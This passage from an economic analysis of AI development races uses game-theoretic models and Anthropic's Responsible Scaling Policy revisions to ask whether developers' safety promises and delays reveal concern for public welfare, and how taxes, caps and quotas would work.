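Nobody in this model works out an optimal strategy. In a population of 100, teams tend to copy those that earn more, and now and then one tries something at random. Unsafe work spreads if its returns against both kinds of opponent, 3(1 − q)s in total, exceed the total of 1 for safe work. The teams are jointly better off working safely if (1 − q)s is below 1. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this gives three regions:

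| Chance of disaster, q | Better for the two teams jointly | What spreads without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Only the middle region needs a remedy. Punishing all unsafe work can provide one, but it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk region, and a regulator may not know which region a new technology is in.

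Han and colleagues therefore let teams promise each other to work safely before the race begins. The promise takes effect only if both sides make it, so it is competitor-contingent. There are five strategies:

- promise, work safely if the other team promises too and unsafely if it does not, and never punish;
- do the same, but punish a partner that cheats;
- promise, then work unsafely;
- refuse to promise, and work unsafely;
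- refuse to promise, but work safely anyway.

A team that punishes a cheating partner slows the partner down but also loses some speed itself. If an institution imposes the punishment instead, teams lose no speed by imposing it, and punishing a partner is no longer one of their strategies.

At a 60% chance of disaster, a team earns 1.2 by exploiting a safe team, 1 when both work safely and 0.6 when both take risks. Risk-takers can therefore exploit a team that always works safely. A team that works safely only with others who have promised to do so earns 1 with its own kind and 0.6 against open risk-takers, who also earn 0.6 against one another. Its strategy therefore spreads, provided that punishment deters false promises. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, mutual risk-taking returns more than 1, so teams that refuse to promise do best, and nobody punishes them for refusing.

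In the simulations, blanket punishment makes safe work common across much of the low-risk region when it slows the offender by 1 and the punisher by 0.3. With voluntary promises, risk-taking prevails there. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, blanket punishment leaves a lot of unsafe work in the middle region. Promises reduce it, although some cheats remain. The pattern is similar when an institution does the punishing. Halving its penalty lessens the over-regulation that blanket punishment causes but weakens the results in the middle region.

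What counts as over-regulation depends on whose losses are included. In this model, a disaster harms only the teams that took the risk. At a 20% chance of disaster, unsafe work is 20% better for the two teams, but if outsiders also lost more than two-thirds of the prize in a disaster, safe work would be better overall. A system that lets developers escape every sanction by declining to promise would then protect developers rather than outsiders. Such a system is much better suited to errors that harm the developer than to catastrophes.

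Han and colleagues also assume that someone enforces the promises, and they say that sanctions are essential to the result. They distinguish their scheme from soft law, meaning codes of conduct and standards that governments cannot directly enforce. Their teams follow fixed strategies whatever happens in the race, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found, in exploratory analysis, that a player's position and the opponent's behaviour both mattered. That experiment left commitment and monitoring for later research, so it does not show whether a player who promised to be safe would keep the promise after falling behind.

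### A promise that its author can rewrite

A developer can usually amend its own framework. Schelling's buyer was at risk if the seller could reach the third party and have the bet cancelled, but a company that writes its own rules can release itself from them. Kelsey (2006) found an extreme version of this problem in a model of corporate governance, where a firm that cannot commit to keeping its constitution unchanged loses all its market power in the limit.

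A revisable promise still has some force if revising it brings a loss, which may be a fine, resignations or having to justify the change publicly. In the pact between two profit-seekers, a developer that breaches gains 0.9 in that period. A loss above 0.9 would sustain the pact even if neither developer cared about the future, and a loss of 0.5 would lower the minimum d from 0.47 to 0.29. The welfare-maximiser that promised a speed of 0.57 gains less than 0.05 by breaking its promise, so a very small loss is enough to make it keep its promise.

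The cost of rewriting a promise can be too high, because some promises turn out to be mistakes. Suppose that later managers would gain 1 by abandoning a sound promise and 3 by abandoning a mistaken one. A rewriting cost of 2 would stop them from abandoning the sound promise but let them abandon the mistaken one. The cost is wasted whenever they incur it, and Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best arrangement never needs such waste when there are only two possible states. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected this in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showing that the best arrangement can include such waste even with two states.

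Requiring advance notice can deter a breach as well as a penalty can. If a developer has to publish a change before acting on it, its rival can respond sooner. Suppose the rival returns to racing halfway through the period of the breach. The cheat then earns about 0.95 in that period (half of 1.9), less than the 1 it would have earned by keeping its word. The pact therefore holds however little the developers value the future, even though either can rewrite its promise at any time. Requiring notice only after the change takes effect doesn't have this advantage.

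The freedom to rewrite a promise also changes what outsiders can learn from it. The careless developer stayed silent because it would have lost 4 by promising and gained only 2. If it can rewrite the promise later, the loss might fall to 1.5, and it will promise too. Outsiders then learn nothing from the announcement and have to wait for a hard case. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that careful developers rewrite in 10% of hard cases and careless ones in 50%. After a rewrite, the chance that the developer is careful drops from 50% to 17%. If the developer keeps its promise, the chance rises to 64%.

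This loss of trust is one of the drawbacks of rewriting a commitment, and its size depends on the excuse. If careful developers would also have rewritten in half of all such cases, for instance because a reckless rival was about to overtake them, observers learn nothing about a developer's character from the rewrite, and it does not damage the developer's reputation. A company that rewrites its pause promise, as Anthropic has done, therefore has reason to point to its competitors whether or not they were the cause. The excuse is more believable if the original text named the conditions under which the promise would lapse.

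Finally, a promise determines what happens when the board can't agree to change it. A board of five, for example, might need three votes for any decision. A model passes the danger threshold, and two directors want to pause training, two want to continue and one abstains. Without a promise, training continues because there aren't three votes to stop it. If the framework already requires a pause, training stops because there aren't three votes to lift the requirement. The directors and their opinions are the same in both cases. A model that represents the company as one decision-maker with one objective, whether welfare or profit, predicts the same action with or without the promise.

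## What developers' frameworks and conduct show

The three positions on a developer's objective imply different behaviour. An analyst can compare these predictions with the promises the developer makes, how it revises them, and what it does when nobody can force it to act.

| | Maximises welfare | Pursues its own payoff against rivals | Gives welfare some weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises it makes | Any that do society more good than harm | Those that win staff, customers or lighter regulation, or restrain rivals | Also those that prevent a lot of harm at a modest cost to the company |
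| Dependence on rivals | Where rivals' conduct changes what the promise does for the public | Where keeping the promise alone would lose ground | For either reason |
| Revisions | After learning something new about the risk or about rivals | When the promise becomes expensive or the threat of regulation recedes | For either reason |
| Slowing down alone | Yes, unless rivals would undo the gain | Only if its own exposure to a catastrophe outweighs the lost ground | Yes, up to a limited cost |

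Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful case because the company has issued nine versions since 2023 and explained many of the changes. But Anthropic is only one company, and it tells investors it was founded largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so its record is a poor guide to its competitors' motives.

### The pause promise and its replacement

Until 2026, the policy contained a promise much like the one in the opening example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it recommends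 for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, but the earlier policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models regardless of what the others did. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post.

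Anthropic's plans fall further short of its recommendations for some threats than for others. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to defeat, but its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers.

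The difference is largest for models that automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends industry-wide security that holds against the most capable states and against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic promises only to carry them out, not to reach the level of security it recommends for the industry.

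Anthropic therefore commits itself to standards it can meet alone at a bearable cost. A company that gave welfare moderate weight would do this, because it would adopt safeguards that cost little relative to the harm they prevent. So would a profit-seeking company that wanted a good reputation at low cost. Even a welfare-maximising company might make the same commitments if it believed that very expensive safeguards at one developer would achieve little while the others went without them.

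Anthropic has kept at least one of its unilateral promises early. It aimed to build an internal method for finding ways round its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months ahead of the target date. Better tests of the filters protect the public as well as protecting Anthropic from a scandal, so this success does not favour any of the three positions.

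### Was the old promise a commitment?

Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of removing its only real brake, a safety promise made in 2023, once that promise became a competitive disadvantage. According to the post, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $183 billion in September 2025, when the promise was still in force. It dropped the promise in February 2026, the same month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused the change.

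The dates are weaker evidence than they first appear. Anthropic's value rose about 46-fold while the promise stood, which is hard to explain if a larger prize was enough to end it. A defender of the competitive explanation can reply that the promise required almost no sacrifice in those years, because no model was close enough to the danger thresholds to trigger a pause. By 2026 the prize was larger, the models were stronger, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to need a pause. Because these changes happened together, the timing doesn't show which of them mattered.

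Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others carried on, had not yet arisen. A company might revise a promise before it has to keep it because it expects to break it and wants people to be able to plan for that. It might also do so to avoid blame, since abandoning a pause in the middle of an emergency would reveal much more about its priorities.

A promise can still work as a commitment even if its author can rewrite it. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with acting as a "forcing function", a deadline that made staff finish safety work they might otherwise have put off. A promise can have that effect for two years even if it would not have survived a real test. But as a guarantee to the public that Anthropic would stop, the policy was only as strong as the obstacles to changing it. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer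 propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the date it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give any advance notice.

The company's revisions have loosened some requirements and added new checks. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company gave technical or organisational reasons for many of the changes. Analysts would reach opposite conclusions about whether it was escaping its promises if one counted only the loosened requirements and another only the new checks.

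Legal enforceability also depends on which document a promise appears in. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and covers the requirements of laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports an objection from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A company worried about liability would keep its ambitious promises out of a document a court could enforce. A public-spirited company might do the same so that it could publish goals it had only an even chance of meeting.

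### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
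| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

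Together, these conditions leave out a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is where the models of competing firms predict the least restraint. The condition on competitors is demanding because it applies to all of them. If there were four, and each independently had an 80% chance of giving Anthropic the strong evidence it needs, the chance that all four did so would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds and will have to use its judgement.

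Each of the three positions can account for these clauses. A welfare-maximiser would promise to delay while in the lead because the delay reduces risk without letting anyone less careful get ahead. But a selfish company could make the same promise, since it gives up little by delaying when it has a clear lead. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab whose speed does not affect its chance of winning the prize accepts a month's delay for less than a tenth of the risk reduction that a racing lab requires. The promise ends when the company loses its lead, which is when keeping it would begin to endanger the company's position.

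The clauses rule out a simple model in which all developers share one welfare function and one view of the risk, because conditional promises would be pointless in that model. Anthropic showed by writing the appendix that it does not expect its competitors to behave as Anthropic's own public objective would require.

Two provisions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) limit how freely the company can cite its rivals to justify going ahead. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. When this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible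 Scaling Officer. Version 3.1, issued five weeks after 3.0, also makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when none of the three conditions applies.

### When a lone pause makes things worse

Anthropic's argument for the change is about public welfare, but its conclusion depends on how rivals would respond to a pause and how much worse it would be if they led. The two-developer example can show how much each of these matters to the conclusion.

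Suppose both developers are racing at a speed of 2, where welfare is 0 and expected harm is 8. Developer 1 then stops completely. Its profit-seeking rival speeds up to 2.4. Harm nevertheless falls to

½ × 2.4² = 2.88,

and welfare rises to

3 × 2.4 − ½ × 2.4² − ½ × 2.4² = 1.44.

The rival's response alone does not make the pause harmful.

Suppose that society gains v for each unit by which developer 1 is ahead and loses v for each unit by which it is behind. This adds nothing while the two developers are level. After the pause, developer 1 is 2.4 units behind and welfare is 1.44 − 2.4v, so the pause does more harm than good if v is above 0.6. The direct public benefit of a unit of progress is 1, so in this example Anthropic's conclusion requires a unit of developer 1's lead to be worth more than 60% of that.

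An AI company's lead could well be good for the world. The company might do safety research that nobody else would do, or set standards that others copied. Amodei argues that a developer can do more to improve the industry's practices when it is ahead, although he says it still has some influence from behind. He adds that Anthropic must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is another reason to value a lead held by a company in a democracy. But the company has a commercial interest in believing that its lead is good for the world, and every competitor could use the same argument to justify its own refusal to pause.

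A pause is also only one way to slow down. Even when v is 2, far above the level at which stopping becomes harmful, developer 1's best speed is 1.44, well below the racing speed of 2. So even if a full stop would backfire, that doesn't justify continuing at full speed. A company that accepted the argument against stopping and cared about the public would still look for smaller delays.

### Deciding that a threshold has been met

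A framework's commitments take effect only when someone, usually the developer itself, decides that a model or company has reached a threshold. If reaching the threshold means delays or intrusive reviews, the developer has a reason to define it narrowly, test for it late, or interpret ambiguous results as just short of the threshold.

Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since version 3.1, the threshold is met if a set of models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI's own contribution could plausibly explain the doubling.

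In version 3.1, the company compared the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had seen over at least three generations of models without such help. If progress without AI would run at 10 points a year on a capability index, the fastest earlier pace was 13 and the current pace is 22, then the pace has doubled under version 3.1, which requires 20, but not under version 3.4, which also requires 26. Version 3.4 also required further acceleration to be likely, where previously it only had to be possible.

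Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. If AI were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace might stay constant, and the company would not count that as crossing the threshold. This reason is coherent, but the revision also made it easier for the company to say it had not yet reached the threshold.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after the stricter definition took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

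On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its sale of shares. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its newest released model had not met the threshold, according to a report dated 9 November. Two weeks before the declaration, the company had warned in the prospectus only that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

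This seems to count against the suspicion that a developer will always avoid such a declaration. Anthropic could have waited for measured results, which by its own account lag behind the research. But it had other reasons to make the declaration. A company that sells shares can be sued if its prospectus omits something important, and the news may have appealed to investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business plan centres on AI that builds better AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic was also claiming that its plan is working when it declared that research is accelerating.

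It is also unclear what Anthropic gave up by making the declaration. Zinner points out that Anthropic gave no date or size for the expected acceleration and did not say which models it meant. Since it did not count its newest released model as having crossed the threshold, the competitor-contingent commitments might not yet have applied. Even if they did, the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor was close. If the same finding had automatically triggered a six-month pause, announcing it would have been much better evidence of concern for the public.

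### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed early training of its next model by at least six weeks. None of the three commitments that depend on competitors' conduct appears to have required this, and the company presented it as voluntary. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, according to Mathur. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. The delay is evidence against the strictest form of that prediction, although six weeks is short and Anthropic did not promise to delay again.

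Public concern is a straightforward explanation. If the leading companies are three months apart, six weeks is about half of a lead, and a company that cared only about its rank would be reluctant to give that up. Yet each of the other possible motives fits too:

- Part of the work protects the company's own property. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and built restricted computing clusters, which make it harder to steal its models and its research secrets. Those secrets are valuable to competitors.
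- Anthropic faces legal risk. It told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, as described in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.
- Its reputation is tied to the whole industry's. The filing warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models were not involved, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.
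- Regulation may be coming anyway. Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess alignment and security before training a new frontier model. A developer that already does so would find the law cheaper to obey than its rivals would.

The warning about reputation also matters for the models, because if a catastrophe at any developer brings losses to all of them, each has a private reason to care about its competitors' safeguards as well as its own. A recommendation for the whole industry then serves the interests of the company that makes it. The hazard externality remains, because the public bears harm that no developer pays for.

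It is hard to use the cost of the delay to tell these motives apart. In Gan's three-lab race, a lab that arrives a month late loses 2.75% of its expected payoff: 0.25% because the money comes later, and 2.5% because its chance of winning falls. A six-week delay would cost about 3.8%. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and 3.8% of that is roughly $50 billion.

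But the delay also lowers the risk that a catastrophe will destroy the lab's own stake. At the pace that Gan's racing labs settle on, the gain from slowing down slightly is as large as the cost. A purely self-interested lab would therefore lose almost nothing from a short delay, and would profit from one if it thought the danger was slightly greater. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is general. A sacrifice of revenue shows concern for others only if it exceeds what the company gains from its own safety.

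Pressure from staff is another possible cause of the delay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September before his shares had fully vested, accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down. A firm that needs researchers who share his worries may make concessions to keep them, as in Redwood Research's account of developers with limited political will. There is no public evidence that his departure caused the delay.

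### Asking everyone to slow down

In his September plan, Amodei asked companies and governments to manage the pace of AI together. He repeats in his second essay that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI also wants to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

All three positions would predict a call for joint restraint. In the two-developer example, both profit-seekers do better at the planner's speeds than in a race, so both would welcome a rule that bound them equally. A company that was ahead might like it even more, since a common speed limit could preserve its lead. Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators is more informative because the company made it alone, but the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also gain by showing a rival what they are doing.

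The details of a proposed law can reveal more, because a law can restrain every developer and still favour the one that backs it. Amodei argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further, and that a company which complies should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company interested only in its own payoff would want compliance to count as a defence in court. Calvin, however, points to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a comparable bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

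The two documents leave the company's objective uncertain. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism of the draft, or the draft may have been a compromise it thought could pass. But a draft written privately for lawmakers and an essay written for the public are different kinds of evidence, and an analyst who read only the draft would form a different view of the company's objective from one who read only the essay.

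The prospectus has the same limitation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors want reassurance that safety will not ruin them, while recruits and regulators want to hear that the company would give up money for it. He also notes that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares. If so, ordinary shareholders have limited power to make it pursue profit, and its conduct depends more on the values and beliefs of a small group.

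### What would separate the motives

Calvin and Amodei have each listed actions the company has taken. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the end of the pause promise. Amodei's includes support for California's safety law, strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of an earlier model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He concedes that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them.

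The concession explains why the lists do not settle the argument. An action is evidence of a motive only to the extent that it is more likely under that motive than under another. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of adopting a voluntary safety measure if it cares about the public and a 50% chance if it doesn't. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that the company cares should raise that estimate only to 55% after seeing the measure. Five such measures, if independent, would raise it from 50% to 71%. A single action with a 30% chance under public concern and a 3% chance under self-interest would raise it from 50% to 91%.

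Most of the evidence from Anthropic is of the weaker kind. Undemanding unilateral promises, demanding promises that depend on rivals, calls for regulation and short delays are all consistent with any weight the company might place on welfare, if the analyst can freely choose its beliefs about the danger and its competitors. The actions are also not independent, since several of them may be meant to build a good reputation for safety.

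Changes in private incentives are more revealing, as in the two-developer example when the reward for a lead doubled. A new liability rule that made developers pay for more of the harm they cause would also be a useful test, because it would slow a profit-seeker but would not change the choice of a company that already counted all of the harm. An analyst would need to see incentives change without a jump in the models' abilities at the same time, but in 2026 the rewards for being first and the models' abilities rose together.

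Evidence of how a company behaves out of public view would also help. A company that wants credit for safety has little reason to spend money on measures nobody will hear about, although it may still want to avoid accidents and lawsuits. Embedded evaluators could observe whether precautions continue in projects the company does not expect to publicise. They would need to be free to report what they found, and the company would have to be unsure which projects they were watching.

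Laboratory experiments can vary the prize while holding the risk constant, which nobody can do with a real company. But the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had no framework to keep or rewrite, and they did not answer to a board or investors. The experiment can suggest how people respond to being behind, but it does not estimate how much weight a company's directors give to the public's welfare.

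Anthropic's appendix describes two situations that would provide a sharper test: the company gains a clear lead, or all its serious competitors can show that their risks are under control. In either situation, its promise to delay would apply, and keeping it would require a sacrifice. A company that had made the promise only for appearance would be tempted to conclude that the evidence was not strong enough, or that its lead was no longer significant. Outsiders could judge that conclusion only if they had seen the evidence for it. Anthropic has not published some of the forecasts behind its November declaration because it believes they could help other developers move faster.

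## How the wrong objective changes the assessment of a policy

Legislators have to choose rules for AI developers before anyone has settled what those developers want. This uncertainty matters when plausible objectives lead to different assessments of a policy. A policy works by changing what a developer gains or loses from its choices, so an analyst who assumes the wrong objective may miss an effect or predict one that doesn't occur.

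Robert Lucas described the general fault in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters estimated from past data how households and firms had behaved, then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the pattern the forecaster relies on. A model can therefore match decades of data and still give wrong predictions once a government acts on it. Many economists responded by modelling people's aims, which should stay the same when policy changes, but this helps only if the analyst has identified those aims correctly.

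### Three policies for two developers

In the two-developer example, profit-seekers race at a speed of 2 and welfare is 0. A planner would set each speed at 1, for a welfare of 3. Suppose a law caps each developer's speed at 1. Both would slow down to the cap, and welfare would rise from 0 to 3. An analyst who believes that the developers maximise welfare would wrongly conclude that the cap has no benefit, because they would already choose a speed of 1 in that case.

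An analyst who had seen the developers choose a speed of 2 would avoid that mistake but could make another. A planner who counted only a quarter of the harm would choose the same speeds, so the analyst might conclude that the developers know the danger best and that the harm really is that small. The cap would then seem to lower welfare from 6 to 4.5.

A government could instead tax speed. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges a company for the harm it does to others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include risks from rapid frontier development among the harms that AI imposes on others, though they argue that AI taxes can do more than correct such harms. To set the tax in the example, an official works out what one more unit of speed by developer 1 does to everyone else, starting from the planner's speeds:

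- It adds 2 units of harm, of which developer 1 bears 0.5 and others bear 1.5.
- It brings customers and the rest of the public a benefit of 1.
- It puts developer 2 one unit further behind, which costs developer 2 a further 1.

An official who counts only harms and benefits to society, and overlooks the rivalry, sets the tax at 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Each developer then slows only to a speed of 1.67, and welfare reaches 1.67. The right tax also includes the rival's loss, which brings it to 1.5 and slows both developers to a speed of 1. The revenue goes to the public, so the payment itself does not change total welfare.

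The third policy removes the reward for being ahead, for example by sharing government contracts equally among qualified developers. Speed falls from 2 to 1.33 and welfare rises to 2.67. A tax of 0.5 would then be exactly right, because going faster no longer takes anything from the rival.

These are the speeds that an analyst would predict under each objective:

| Policy | Both maximise welfare | A planner who counts a quarter of the harm | Both seek profit |
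|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cap at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax of 1.5 per unit of speed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No reward for a lead | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

The second and third columns agree before any policy changes, so an analyst cannot use past speeds to choose between them. The planner who counts a quarter of the harm ignores both the tax and the reward, because they only transfer money. An analyst could still predict speeds correctly with the potential function, but would have to subtract the tax or the reward from it by hand, which requires knowing that the reward exists.

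### One lab's restraint, a safety quota and the White House Accord

Gan applies a competitive model to policies that governments and companies have actually discussed. In his three-lab race, each lab devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. He compares what happens when one lab adopts a lower research share with what happens when a common rule binds all three:

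| Lower research share | Rivals' share if one lab adopts it | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one lab acting alone achieves less than a third of the reduction that the common rule brings. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again once all three had slowed down.

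The rivals in the table slow down a little, but whether they do depends on the size of the prize. When one lab holds back, the others become more likely to win. If the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, they now have much more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. If the prize is small, they speed up, mainly because the contest between the remaining labs gets closer and a head start is worth more. With three labs, if one holds back only slightly, the two effects cancel when the prize is three times what each lab keeps. Gan assumes that ratio, so the rivals in the table slow down only because the restraint there is large.

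A government might instead require every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%. In the model, labs respond by raising the share they spend on other research from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. Risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if labs also followed a common rule on speed. Labs go faster too if safety research becomes 25% more productive, so risk falls only to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at their old pace.

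The labs in Gan's model cannot choose how much safety research to do. Serving customers earns them nothing, so if they could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety. Real companies need revenue from customers. The model can therefore show how labs change speed in response to a safety quota, but it is a poor guide to how much safety research they would do without one.

Policies that act on the reward compare surprisingly well. If the prize made up a quarter of everything the labs could win, instead of half, the research share would fall to 8% and risk to 49%. Making a head start half as decisive has almost the same effect. Gan notes that arriving first matters less when customers can switch to a later model, so a rule that made switching easier could lower risk by slightly more than the safety quota. An analyst who assumed the labs maximise welfare would have no reason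 to consider such a rule as a safety policy.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention speed.

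In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits may lower risk by increasing safety effort, but the result for the 25% quota suggests that extra effort can lower risk only so far. Writing the four measures into law would make them binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

Other objectives lead to more hopeful forecasts. Welfare-maximising signatories would use the auditors' findings to choose a better speed. Even the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model might slow down if audits let each see what the other was doing, though the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. Gan's labs choose their research shares only once, so they could not react to such information. Gan also does not model how well the audits work.

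Like Gan's other results, these percentages illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for real labs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points.

### More competitors, more resources or a public project

Gan gives each lab its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the total. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

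The number of firms also determines whether giving each of them more resources is dangerous. Up to a critical number, firms expect to benefit from achieving general intelligence. Beyond it, they race even though they expect its arrival to do them more harm than good. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda (2026) explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always speed up arrival. They increase the risk when there are more firms than the critical number, but with fewer firms they can make development safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster.

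A limit on computing power could therefore raise risk in an industry of two or three firms and lower it in a crowded one. An analyst who modelled only a planner controlling the whole industry would miss this difference, because the planner would divide the pool of resources the same way however many firms there were. The result depends on firms drawing on the same scarce resources. If newcomers bring their own chips and researchers, breaking up the industry need not shift effort from safety to speed in the same way.

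Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project sometimes improves welfare. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project offers a safer route to the technology and encourages private firms to be more careful. In the two-developer example, the private firm instead speeds up when its rival starts to maximise welfare. A government considering a public project would need to know which reaction to expect, but the two models predict opposite ones, even though private firms pursue their own interests in both.

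### Weak standards and waiting periods

A minimum safety standard can lower safety if one company relies on another to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share revenue. The first invests in building a general-purpose system, and then a specialist, such as a healthcare firm, adapts the system and adds to it.

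Consider a simplified version with only one quality, safety. Each unit of it brings in revenue of 4, which the companies share equally, and adding s units costs a company s². Three sets of rules then give these results:

| Rule | Added by general developer | Added by specialist | Total safety | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 3 |
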